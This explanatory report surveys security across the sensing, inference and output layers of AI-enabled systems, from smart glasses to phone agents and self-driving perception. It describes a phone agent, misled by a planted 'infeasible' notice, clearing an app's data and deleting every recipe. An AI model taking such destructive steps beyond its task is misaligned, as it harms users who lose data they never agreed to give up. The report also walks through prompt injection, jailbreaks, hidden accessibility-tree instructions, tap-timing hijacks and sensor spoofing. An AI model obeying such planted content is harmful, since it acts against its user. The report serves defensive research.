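# Layered security for AI-enabled systems: sensing, inference and output

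## How AI-enabled systems sense, infer and act, and where their defences sit

An AI-enabled system is a computer system that uses a trained model to interpret input and then acts on that interpretation. The input may be a voice, a camera image, a car's lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser light) or the contents of a screen. The output may be a spoken sentence, a paragraph of text, a payment or a turn of a steering wheel. Most people who secure such systems work on one part. Device makers work on access to the sensors, AI companies on the model, and app developers on what reaches the user.

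The *sensing layer* collects input. The *inference layer* is the model that interprets the input and determines what the system says or does. The *output layer* is the point where text, speech or an action leaves the system, along with any check a developer has put there. A *safeguard* is any component added at any layer to block harmful input, inference or output.

Smart glasses are a convenient example because they run through all three layers in a few seconds. They are also no longer rare. According to market figures cited in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), worldwide shipments of glasses without displays rose by 210% from 2023 to 2024. Shipments in the second half of 2025 were 139% higher than in the same half of 2024. Because the device sits on the face, it can pick up what the wearer sees and hears and, with the right sensors, eye movements,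 head movements and bodily signals.

### One request, from lens to ear

Suppose a museum visitor wears smart glasses and has installed the museum's guide app on her phone. She stops at a glass case, with a dozen other visitors in view, and asks what the object inside is and where to go next.

Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Evil Vizier*, reviewed over 95 papers on systems that connect language models to headsets and glasses, and found that these systems share a general workflow. The device takes in speech, images and motion data, processes them, often into text, and sends a query to one or more models. It then plays the response as sound or shows it as an overlay on the display.

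The maker of the glasses controls the first stage, sensing. The usual defence is an *app-level permission*, with which the operating system allows or refuses an app's use of a sensor but does not control what the app then does with the data. According to Meta's developer page *Permissions and registration*, the wearer grants camera access in the Meta AI app, either once or always. According to Google's *Request hardware permissions for audio glasses and display glasses*, an app must ask for the glasses' camera even if it already has access to the phone's, and Google adds a step in which the wearer first reads, on her phone, the developer's reason for wanting it.

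So permission is based only on the app, the sensor and, in Google's case, a reason written by the developer. It does not depend on what is in front of the camera, so one approval covers both an empty gallery and one full of schoolchildren. After that, the app can store or process the frames it receives, as UploadVR's *Meta's Smart Glasses SDK Is Now Available To Build With* reported of Meta's tools for outside developers.

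The museum's app sends the picture and the question to a model. Today's large models need more computing power than a pair of glasses can carry, so most of the processing usually happens in the cloud, often on another company's model. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen products, including Huawei's glasses, which use Huawei's own model, and RayNeo's, which use Alibaba's Qwen. An outside app can involve another company, since its developer may send the camera images to a third company's model, as UploadVR's *Meta's New SDK Will Let Developers Build Apps For Its Smart Glasses* noted when Meta announced the tools. A firm that owns every stage could pass information from one defence to the next, but three firms would first have to agree on what to share.

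The model provider controls the second stage and defends it with safety training, which makes the model refuse certain requests, and with filters. A *filter*, or classifier, is a separate model or rule that labels an input or output as allowed or blocked. Both defences work on the content of the query, which here is the visitor's words, the picture and any earlier conversation the app has sent. The provider cannot tell from that content whether the other people in the picture agreed to appear in it, whether a prankster has swapped the label on the case, or whether the app sent half of the question to a competitor's model a minute ago.

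The system then answers that the object is an astrolabe and that the next room is up the stairs on the left. The app developer controls this last stage and may check the text against a list of forbidden topics, or hold back an action, such as buying a ticket, until the wearer confirms it. A check at this stage can examine the finished answer, which neither of the earlier defences could, but it usually has no record of how the answer was produced. The directions would therefore look harmless even if the staircase were under repair and somebody had moved the sign.

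Speech is also only part of what leaves the model. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, describe a pair of smart glasses as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is

(*y*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>, *α*<sub>t</sub>) = *F*(*o*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t</sub>, *q*<sub>t</sub>; *B*)

The system takes in recent observations *o*, the stored state *s* and the wearer's intent *q*, and works within a budget *B* of power, heat, network and so on. It produces feedback *y*, an updated stored state and sometimes an action *α*. The stored state is the hard part to defend. If a false label enters the app's memory on Monday, it forms part of the input on Tuesday, and a check on Tuesday's answer has no access to the label. According to the survey, a wearer can retry after a wrong answer, but a false memory or an unauthorised purchase may go on doing damage long after the observation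 that led to it.

### Attacks, and how researchers count them

A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to do something its developer forbids. Suppose the museum runs a treasure hunt for children and has told the guide to keep the answers secret. A child who gets the answers with a cleverly worded request has jailbroken the guide. In a *prompt injection*, the user is the victim. Somebody hides instructions in content that the model reads, and those instructions make it act against the user's intent. For example, a card beside the astrolabe might carry small print telling AI assistants to send everyone to the gift shop. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "direct" for cases where the user types the instructions in.

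An *adaptive attacker* changes approach in response to the defence. A child who finds that the guide refuses every question beginning with "where" may start asking which rooms are not worth a visit. If she rules out one room per question until only one remains, she has carried out a *multi-turn attack*, which is spread over several messages that may each look harmless alone. A filter that judges each message separately would have no reason to block hers.

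The standard measure of such attacks is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of target tasks, on which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a common version counts a task as a success if any one of up to *K* responses passes, so the rate is a fraction of tasks and grows with the number of tries. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>K</sup>. For a *p* of 1%, making 90 attempts raises this chance to about 60% without any improvement in the attack itself.

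The choice of judge matters as much. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and used three automatic procedures to mark the responses. One attack, which relied on translation into less common languages, succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a procedure that only searched for stock phrases of refusal, but in 2.7% according to one in which a language model rated how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers then read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These models are old and small, so the figures do not show how strong current models are, but the problem comes from the scoring method and can arise wherever that method is used. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is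 safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons between unlike quantities. A rate of 30% in one study and 60% in another cannot be used to rank two defences unless the tasks, the number of attempts and the judge are comparable.

The *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access to a resource and cannot be skipped, is an old standard for defences. The US government control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25* requires that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that every access goes through it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A large language model cannot meet the third requirement, which is a reason for caution when a designer uses one model to guard another. An app-level permission comes closer to the standard, but it controls only the app's use of the camera, and most of what could go wrong in the museum happens to the pictures afterwards.

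### The wearer, the bystander and everyone else

Whether a defence works depends a good deal on whom it is meant to protect. In the examples of the moved sign and the card beside the astrolabe, the victim is the user and the attacker is a third party, who need not be in the museum. Zhang, Shayegani and their co-workers assumed an attacker who supplies a software library, ready-made code that seems useful and that unsuspecting developers build into their apps. They demonstrated attacks on Meta's Quest 3 headset and Ray-Ban glasses, on Android and on Microsoft's HoloLens 2. These platforms connect to their models in different ways, but on all of them an attacker could change what the user saw or heard by altering the physical or virtual surroundings of a legitimate query.

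The second possible victim is a bystander, another visitor in view of the camera whom the wearer asks the assistant to identify. Here the wearer is the attacker, so the permission dialog appears to the wrong person and the bystander is never asked for permission.

A user who jailbreaks a model to get help with, say, a fraud or a weapon can harm members of the public who were never near the glasses. NIST uses the term "misuse enablement" for circumventing restrictions that an owner has set, for instance to prevent outputs that could harm others. The camera may play no part in it. Evidence that a safeguard protects one of these groups is therefore weak evidence that it protects the other two, since a good filter against dangerous instructions may be useless to the stranger in the gallery.

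### The claim, and where it comes from

This report tests the claim that a defence which judges only one stage lacks the information needed to stop harm assembled across stages. *UNSEEN* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence at all three layers, argues that device controls cannot prevent a model from profiling someone once the camera has captured them, model controls are hard to enforce person by person, and output filters are brittle against attackers who adapt over many turns.

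The claim that no single stage can stop all harm applies only to defences that have to allow ordinary use. Any stage can stop all harm by blocking everything, as a museum can prevent harm from smart glasses by banning cameras. The claim is also weaker for outputs that are dangerous in any context. Working instructions for a poison are harmful whoever asked and whatever the camera saw, so an output filter has all the information it needs to block them, if it is accurate enough. The claim should be strongest where every piece of information is ordinary, such as a face in a crowd, a name, an employer and a friendly opening line. If defences fail in practice because their filters are poor, better filters might be enough, but they will not help much if the relevant facts were never available at that stage.

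*Defence in depth*, which security engineers borrowed from military planning, means using several safeguards so that an attack must get past all of them. The usual argument for it relies on multiplying the safeguards' miss rates together, which is correct only if they fail independently. NIST warns that filters may fail together with the models they monitor.

*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on *compound AI systems*, which join several models to databases and software tools on shared hardware. Its layers are application, software and hardware, which form a stack rather than a path from sensor to output. Researchers had already published many attacks on each layer, but a lot of them require special access. Banerjee and colleagues argue that a weakness in one layer can supply the access needed to attack another. For example, someone who can add entries to the database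 from which a model draws its facts can make the model spread falsehoods. In a company with careful administrators, that person would have to be an insider, but a flaw in the surrounding software may let an outsider add the entries, making the attack realistic.

Banerjee and colleagues also list the parties involved in such a system, including the hardware manufacturer, the cloud operator, the model's owner and the developers of third-party software. They conclude that a single defence is hard to devise with so many parties involved, and they call for software and hardware defences at every stage. They reason from published attacks and do not measure the combined ones, but Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) later demonstrated two combinations in practice in *Cascade*. Both works are mainly about what attackers can combine. The further claim that defenders at a single stage lack the information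 to notice a combined attack needs separate evidence.

### What different studies can establish

That evidence comes from different kinds of work. By reading a platform's documentation and code, researchers can establish what a permission covers, for instance that Meta's camera permission is granted to an app, but not how many apps abuse it. In physical experiments, researchers present a false signal to a real sensor and show that an effect is possible at a certain distance and in a certain light. These experiments don't establish whether anyone outside a laboratory would attempt it.

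In adversarial tests, people or automated tools attack a model or a filter. A successful attack proves that there is a vulnerability, but failure to find one is weaker evidence of security, since NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find. Statistical measurement uses a large collection of attacks to count how often each safeguard misses them and how often two safeguards miss the same ones. The results hold for attacks that resemble those in the collection.

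None of this shows what happens to the person at the receiving end. Researchers need user studies to observe whether a wearer follows bad advice or the target of a con grows suspicious. These studies tend to be small (Yu and colleagues had 60 participants), and participants know they are being studied. Field records (incident reports and logs from systems in use) show what real attackers choose to do outside a study, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed or that a company didn't disclose.

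## What device permissions control and what they leave open

On Android, which most of the published studies use, an app's developer lists every protected resource the app may need in a file that ships with the app. The system grants access to low-risk resources, such as the internet, without asking the user. For the camera, the microphone and other resources that Android classes as "dangerous", it shows the user a dialog, normally when the app first needs the resource, and stores the answer under the app's identity. Whenever the app tries to open the camera, a system service checks the stored answer and either delivers the frames or returns an error.

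An app cannot easily bypass this check, because Android runs each app in a sandbox, an isolated space from which the app can reach hardware and other apps' data only through the system. *ActReal* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, describes sandboxing and permissions as Android's main means of keeping apps apart. A torch app written to spy on the phone's owner cannot get pictures unless the owner agrees.

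In the museum, one approval covered whatever the camera saw because the permission check *g*(*a*, *r*) depends only on the app *a* and the resource *r*. Whether a picture harms anyone also depends on the frame's content *x*, the inference *m* and the destination *d* of the result. The frame may include a stranger's face reflected in the glass case, and a model may read her employer off her lanyard. The app could then send the frame to an advertiser, and no dialog would appear because internet access counts as low-risk. To prevent the harmful cases, a stricter rule on *a* and *r* would also have to block pictures of the astrolabe.

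### Apps that ask for too much

Early research on permissions looked for apps that request access they never use. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) introduced Stowaway, a tool that lists the system functions a compiled app calls, works out which permissions those calls need, and compares the result with what the app requests. About a third of the 940 apps tested requested more permissions than they needed, often because the documentation had confused the developers. At the time, Android asked users to approve all of an app's permissions at installation. A follow-up, *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean.

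Those figures are out of date, since phones now show permission dialogs for sensitive resources while the app is running. Stowaway also detects only permissions that an app requests but does not use. The museum guide does use the camera, so its request would pass, and the newer dialogs do not remove this limit. Kim, Goutam and colleagues later analysed 17 augmented-reality systems and 45 popular apps for them, and concluded that such apps often get unrestricted access to sensor data and so have far more privilege than they need.

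Users of apps built on language models type in much of the sensitive data themselves, so it never passes through a sensor permission. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) studied OpenAI's GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that outside developers can publish. A GPT may contain "Actions", which send data to a server outside OpenAI. In May 2024 the researchers collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, and used a language model to sort the Actions' descriptions of the data they collected into 145 types. A fifth of the Actions collected ten or more items. By the researchers' count, 9.1% of GPTs contained Actions that collected passwords, access tokens or other credentials, which OpenAI's rules forbade. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies.

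The researchers read the Actions' descriptions and did not watch the traffic, so they measured what developers had set the Actions up to request, not what the servers kept. They also noted that when a GPT contains several Actions, the model processes all of their descriptions in one shared context, the text it works from. The Actions had no barrier between them like the sandbox that separates apps on a phone, so a malicious Action could try to get at information the user had supplied for another.

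### The confused deputy

An attacker who lacks a permission may be able to induce a trusted program to use its own permission on the attacker's behalf, which security researchers call the *confused deputy* problem. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case. A compiler, a program that translates code, could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing file. A user who had no right to change that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing file.

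In the paper's definition, a confused deputy occurs when a user lacks a privilege, a deputy holds it, and the deputy exercises it as a result of the user's request. The compiler contained no broken access check. The system correctly determined that the compiler was allowed to write to the directory.

For years, phone apps that lack a permission have sometimes been able to get around the restriction by going through another program that has it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an Android app that has no location permission but obtains the phone's location through the system's settings app. The usual remedy is for the program carrying out a request to use the requester's permissions instead of its own. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks a company's AI agent for everyone's salary.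 The agent can read the personnel database but the employee cannot, so the agent should refuse.

This remedy works only if the deputy can tell who is making the request. That is easy when the employee has logged in, but much harder when the request is inside a document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, one of which contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential from a caller it recognises. It cannot tell that the payment request came from an email, because that information was lost two steps earlier.

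### Phone agents as deputies

An agent that operates a phone is an unusually powerful deputy. Some manufacturers build agents into the operating system. Other agents control the phone through a debugging connection meant for developers, or through Android's accessibility service, which exists for people who have difficulty seeing or touching a screen. This service gives the agent a structured description of the screen, called the *accessibility tree*, and lets it press buttons in other apps. Suppose the museum visitor asks such an agent to look up the closing time in the guide app and text it to a friend. The guide app has no permission to send messages, but the agent reading its screen can send them.

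An attacker may not need an app on the phone. In *Hijacking JARVIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can only publish content that other people's apps display, such as a product description or a social media post. They tested seven agents on 58 tasks, and in scenarios written by human experts the misleading content diverted the agents 28.8% of the time on average. In one case, an agent asked to delete one recipe encountered a false notice that the task was infeasible. It then went to the phone's settings and cleared the recipe app's data, which removed every recipe, and it had permission for each step it took. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentage is a poor guide to current products.

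More recent models still have this weakness. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, placed instructions in notifications, web pages, calendar entries, contacts and other content that an agent might read during an ordinary task. Most of the attacks were meant to make the agent open the settings, find the phone's build number and report it, as a harmless stand-in for theft. The researchers ran 420 trials on physical phones with two open-source agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, and two open-weight models.

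| Framework and model | Attack succeeded | Agent took at least one unauthorised action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MobileRun, Gemma4:31B | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| MobileRun, Qwen3.6:35B | 54.4% | 56.1% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma4:31B | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6:35B | 15.0% | 27.5% |

The MobileRun figures include an attack on a feature that Mobile-Use lacks. On the eight attacks tested on both frameworks, MobileRun averages 80% and 49%, so the gap between the frameworks remains. The individual rates are rough because each setting had only five trials. Still, the choice of model and framework clearly makes a large difference, and Android permission dialogs don't show which model or framework is in use.

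One of the attacks used text that the agent could read in the accessibility tree but the user could not see on the screen. It succeeded in 95% of MobileRun trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen. Also giving the agent a screenshot as a cross-check had mixed effects. With Gemma, it cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 62% in MobileRun's planning mode but raised it from 85% to 90% in the direct mode. In earlier tests on fixed screenshots, Liu and colleagues found that misleading content diverted GPT-4o more often when it had both text and image (44% of cases) than when it had only text (29%).

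Screenshots can also contain things that a person looking at the same phone does not see. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed that five open-source agents nevertheless treated screenshots as a faithful record. The researchers assumed that the victim had installed a malicious app, and tried seven attacks on the screenshots and on the channels that carry commands. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six. One attack stole data without needing any permission. By combining attacks, an app with only the permission to use shared storage could run commands on the computer the user was using to control the agent. The researchers recommend keeping screenshots in memory, where other apps cannot alter them, and authenticating the channels that carry commands.

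Most of the attacks described so far put something false or hostile in front of the model, and a better model might spot it. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of attack that a better model could not spot, because the screen changes after the agent has looked at it. The researchers tested six agents against an app that held no dangerous permissions. The agents took an average of about 4 to 15 seconds between looking at the screen and tapping it. If another app comes to the front during that delay, the tap lands on that app instead. Attacks that needed a single misdirected action succeeded every time, and longer ones got agents to delete files and uninstall apps. None of the 67 malware scanners on VirusTotal flagged the app.

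In the basic version of this attack, the model's reasoning was correct for the screen it had seen, so a filter that searched the content for hostile instructions would have found none. Restricting the agent to a list of approved apps made the attack more reliable, because the agent returned to the attacker's app whenever it was anywhere else. Qian and colleagues trace the fault to agents that do not verify which app will receive a tap. The natural fix is to check this at the moment of the tap, when the information is available to the operating system but not to the model.

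All four studies tested research or open-source agents, and manufacturers' built-in agents may have better protected channels. But the delay that Qian and colleagues measured comes mainly from the time a large model takes to respond, so it also affects a built-in agent unless its maker locks the screen or repeats the check. Designers can also put a mediator between the screen and the agent, or isolate the parts of an agent that handle different apps, but ordinary permissions include neither measure.

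Much of the research on protecting AI on phones has aimed instead to prevent theft of the model. In July 2026, Huang, Zheng and colleagues surveyed attacks and defences for models that run on the phone itself. They distinguish the integrity of the input, the security of the stored model and the isolation of the environment in which it runs, and they describe existing protection as "model-centric". All 26 representative defences they list address theft of the model, and 22 address nothing else. One reason is that a thief can take a model apart on his own phone, whereas an attack through the input normally requires some control over what the victim feeds in. Huang and colleagues therefore regard input attacks as less practical. That is reasonable when someone photographs her own skin for a diagnosis app, but not when an agent reads whatever a shop or a stranger has put on the screen. They recognise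 that agents change the risk, and call for permissions limited to a single task, records of where content came from, and confirmation and rollback for sensitive operations.

### Giving the app less than the picture

A camera permission gives an app everything in view, but the operating system could share less. In *Enabling Fine-Grained Permissions for Augmented Reality Applications With Recognizers*, Jana, Molnar and colleagues (2013) proposed that the operating system run *recognisers*, components that take in the raw image and pass on only the objects they detect, such as a hand position or a face. An app would request permission for a particular recogniser and never receive the video. The researchers examined 87 augmented-reality apps then on sale and found that four recognisers would cover the needs of almost all of them.

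In the museum, the guide app would receive the words "astrolabe, case 14" and no picture. The image of the stranger reflected in the glass would not reach the app, its developer or the company that runs the model, so nobody would have to trust a promise to delete it. This improves on the ordinary permission because the decision now depends partly on the content *x*. Identity-gated sensing goes further and makes the release of data depend on who is in view.

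The weak point is the list of recognisers, which can cover only the tasks that designers anticipate. Apps in 2013 did a few predictable things, such as tracking a body or reading a marker. A visitor in 2026 may ask why the engraving looks worn on one side, and the answer could depend on any detail in the image, so no recogniser can replace the image itself. The system could run a large model on the device and release only its answer, but that model would then be the inference layer, with the same vulnerability to small print on a card. A designer could instead keep recognisers for common tasks and send the full image for the rest, but the more unusual questions the wearer asks, the more often strangers' faces would leave the glasses.

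If the device maker supplies all the recognisers, outside developers must wait for the ones they need, but if developers supply their own, their code again has access to the raw video. *Securing Recognizers for Rich Video Applications* proposes limiting the damage by separating a recogniser from the rest of the app and restricting what it can do. None of these measures controls the destination *d*, however. The guide app can still sell the list of objects the visitor stopped at, and a list of clinic doors or political posters would reveal more about her than many photographs.

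### Asking again, or predicting the answer

A one-time grant, which phones and Meta's glasses already offer, is a more modest change. The visitor allows the camera for this visit, and the app needs her permission again next week. This protects her from an app she has forgotten about, which is perhaps the most common way an old permission becomes dangerous. It does not affect the frames the app has already collected, which the developer can keep for years after the permission expires.

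One-time grants also require the user's attention, which an agent would quickly exhaust. To book a flight, an agent may need a name, a date of birth, a passport number, a calendar and a payment card, and a dialog for each would leave the user doing much of the work. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither established permission scheme fits agents. Permissions granted at installation depend on the developer knowing in advance what the app will need, while those granted during use are practical only if the app needs a few things. The paper proposes an assistant that learns a user's choices and answers permission requests on the user's behalf.

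In one study, 205 people in the United States were first asked to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data a tool requested, participants could always share it, never share it, or share or withhold it just this once and be asked again next time. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task did not require. Participants were fairly consistent within a subject such as entertainment or health, which makes their choices predictable, but they were not especially careful, and nobody gave appropriate answers throughout. When participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

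The assistant combines a language model, which is given the user's earlier choices, with a statistical method that draws on the choices of similar users. It matched the participant's decision in 85.1% of cases, whereas granting every request would have matched 69%. In the test set, it granted 15.2% of the 2,319 requests that participants had refused, which amounts to roughly 350 releases of data that someone had said never to share. It also refused 14.8% of the 5,244 requests that participants had granted, or about 780 needless refusals. With no history of a user's choices, it matched 66.9% of decisions, slightly fewer than granting every request would have. With a history of one to four queries, it matched 77.7%.

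A wrong grant is usually worse than a wrong refusal, because leaked data can't be taken back, whereas a refusal means that the user has to step in or the booking fails. Suppose a wrong grant does *c* times as much harm as a wrong refusal, and *p* is the probability that the user would agree. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*c* from granting and *p* from refusing, so the assistant should grant only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If a leaked passport number is 19 times as bad as an interrupted booking, the threshold is 95%. When Wu, Yang and colleagues applied a strict threshold of this general kind to the assistant's own confidence, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the assistant could decide only 25.9% of requests, leaving the rest to the user.

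Errors were also concentrated in categories where they matter. The assistant refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that participants had allowed, which would make it poorly suited to shopping. In the social category, which included text messages and dating, it granted 23.3% of the requests that participants had refused.

Even these results come from the easier part of the problem. The researchers trained and tested the assistant only on "always" and "never" answers, but on average more than half of the answers in the study were "ask me next time", which in effect declined an automatic decision. Accuracy here also means agreement with the user, so an assistant that learned from someone who overshares would score well by oversharing for her. The assistant also learns only from the device's owner. The stranger reflected in the museum's glass case has no history of choices with the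 visitor's assistant, and ignoring her refusal could not count as an error because nobody recorded that refusal.

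## Experiments with false sensor readings

App-level permissions do not affect whether the camera's picture represents the world accurately. The moved sign would still mislead the museum guide even if every permission were granted and every frame were delivered unaltered. Sensor integrity, the match between a reading and the scene that produced it, needs its own defences.

Protecting the model does not ensure that its sensor readings are true. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) set out a threat model for AI that runs on the device where the data is collected, such as a drone or a heart monitor. They describe four attackers: one who can only choose inputs and watch the outputs, one who controls software on the device, one who has captured a device, and one who can take the chip apart in a laboratory. The defender's goals include keeping the model secret and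 unaltered, running it correctly, and making it robust to misleading inputs. Oesch and colleagues treat these goals as independent, and point out that a misleading image can fool a model even if its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are fully protected. A device can prove that it runs the approved model on approved software and still be processing a picture of a forged road sign.

Keeping a model secret has some indirect value, because a thief can practise attacks on a stolen copy. Oesch and colleagues suggest giving each device in a fleet a slightly different model, so that an attack tuned on one works less well on the rest, but it is not yet known whether this would protect a fleet. An attacker can also practise on a public model that does a similar job, as researchers usually do when they attack cars.

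### From a false object to a braking car

Driving is the best-studied case. In a typical self-driving system, detection finds objects in the sensor data, and fusion combines the evidence from several sensors. Tracking links detections over time, prediction estimates where each object will go, planning chooses a manoeuvre, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. An attack on a sensor affects a passenger only if the error persists through all these stages.

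Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, drew published attacks on cars, ground robots and drones as graphs that trace each attack from the physical interference, through each internal error, to a consequence such as a collision. Every link has conditions, some requiring that the attacker can control what the error looks like (precision) and others that the error persists over many frames (continuity).

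If an attacker makes a lidar report a car that does not exist, the fake car must appear close by to cause hard braking directly. A lidar receives a dense pattern of points from a close object, so a convincing fake is hardest to produce at short range. According to the survey, this attack is technically difficult against a modern lidar at distances under about five metres. A more distant fake that seems to move is more plausible. The tracker assigns it a path, the predictor extends that path into the real car's lane, and the planner brakes, though each of these stages may have worked as designed given its input.

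The longer route requires false readings that stay consistent from frame to frame. An earlier experiment cited in the survey found that sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame. Ordinary engineering also makes the attack harder. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths the paths of objects because detection is always a little noisy, and it may make no prediction for an object that barely moves. One published attack relied on small errors about a parked car growing into a large error about where the car would go, but Apollo would never make that prediction. Experiments that simply connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor omit such details and can overstate the danger.

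They can also miss dangers that arise between stages. Using recorded driving data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues switched the label on a nearby object from car to motorcycle. After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history, which left the system with no prediction for a real vehicle. In another test, an error of less than a metre in the system's estimate of its own position made it predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it, although detection and tracking were working correctly. The researchers present these tests as demonstrations of the idea, not as proof that an attacker could do the same on a road. A defender can treat a change of label from car to motorcycle as evidence of a fault, but only a component that keeps information from previous frames can detect the change.

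### When camera and lidar disagree

Fusion is a form of defence in depth inside the sensing layer. In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own detector, and the system compares the results. It projects the lidar's box around an object onto the camera image, then divides the area shared with the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two boxes as one object. A false object that appears only in the lidar data therefore stands out. In *early fusion*, the system merges the data before looking for objects, which preserves more detail but leaves no separate detections to compare.

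Detecting a disagreement between sensors does not show which one is right. Suppose an attacker has a chance *a* of fooling the camera and *b* of fooling the lidar, and the two are independent. If the system registers an object only when both sensors detect it, the attacker can create a ghost object with probability *ab*, but can hide a real pedestrian with probability *a* + *b* − *ab*, since fooling either sensor is enough. If both chances are 20%, the attacker has a 4% chance of creating the ghost and a 36% chance of hiding the pedestrian. If the system needs only one detection to register an object, these two probabilities are swapped. Real systems weigh sensor data in more complicated ways, and many of the attacks in the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues would work only where the fused result depends mainly on the sensor under attack.

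The multiplication also fails when a single cause misleads both sensors, which is called correlated failure. Researchers have made physical objects that the camera and the lidar both overlook. Others have found false lidar objects that are consistent with the camera image. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so its image does little to rule out a false distance along the same line of sight. Even true readings can mislead if they come from different moments. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, a widely used fusion model missed a vehicle ten metres ahead.

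*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven examined systems that fuse several sensors, and some of these interfered with just one sensor. Sixteen of the 48 proposed a defence at the level of fusion, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. The paper also reports a simulation in which matching false evidence from camera and lidar could make an early-fusion system confidently detect objects that were not there. The simulation assumed that an attacker could create both false readings in the right place at the right time, so it tested the fusion software but not how hard the attack would be outdoors.

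Zhang, Luo and colleagues found the same gap. In the first version of their survey, researchers had tested 3 of 47 attacks on object detection or localisation against fused sensors, and in the 2026 revision the count was 4 of 59. The survey does not count how many studies measured a vehicle's movement and how many measured only the detector's output, but these figures show that researchers have rarely checked whether an error persists after sensor fusion. This is as much a reason to doubt the common advice to add another sensor as it is to doubt many of the published attacks, because hardly anyone has tested that advice either.

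### Traffic signs and cars on sale

Traffic signs allow a more direct test because many ordinary cars already read them. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. Most later work used research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) list six studies that used printed patches or posters to hide real signs from a recogniser or make it detect false ones. Two of the six included a commercial vehicle, and each of those two tested only one vehicle model.

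In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent cars from among the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They tested three published sign-hiding attacks on stop signs and 25 mph signs, preparing each attack with two public research models. Because not every car reads both kinds of sign, this left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model. Of these, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when an attack prepared on one model was tried on another. Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues' versions worked about as well as the originals or better on the research models.

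Both successful attacks hid stop signs from the same car, which still read speed-limit signs correctly under every attack. One of the two used a method that had transferred to other models only 18.9% of the time in the original paper. The low average therefore does not show that this car is safe from such attacks.

The researchers think one major reason for the failures is a feature they call *spatial memorisation*. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Such a car needs to detect a sign only once on the approach, so an attacker who wants to hide it must defeat every detection attempt. If the chance of defeating attempt *i* is *f*<sub>i</sub>, the chance of hiding the sign through all *m* attempts is the product *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>…*f*<sub>m</sub>.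 Earlier studies had averaged these chances, which makes an attack that works half the time look half as dangerous as a perfect one. To measure the difference, Wang and colleagues re-scored the three attacks on the research models they were designed for, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

| Year of the attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a system with memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
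| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

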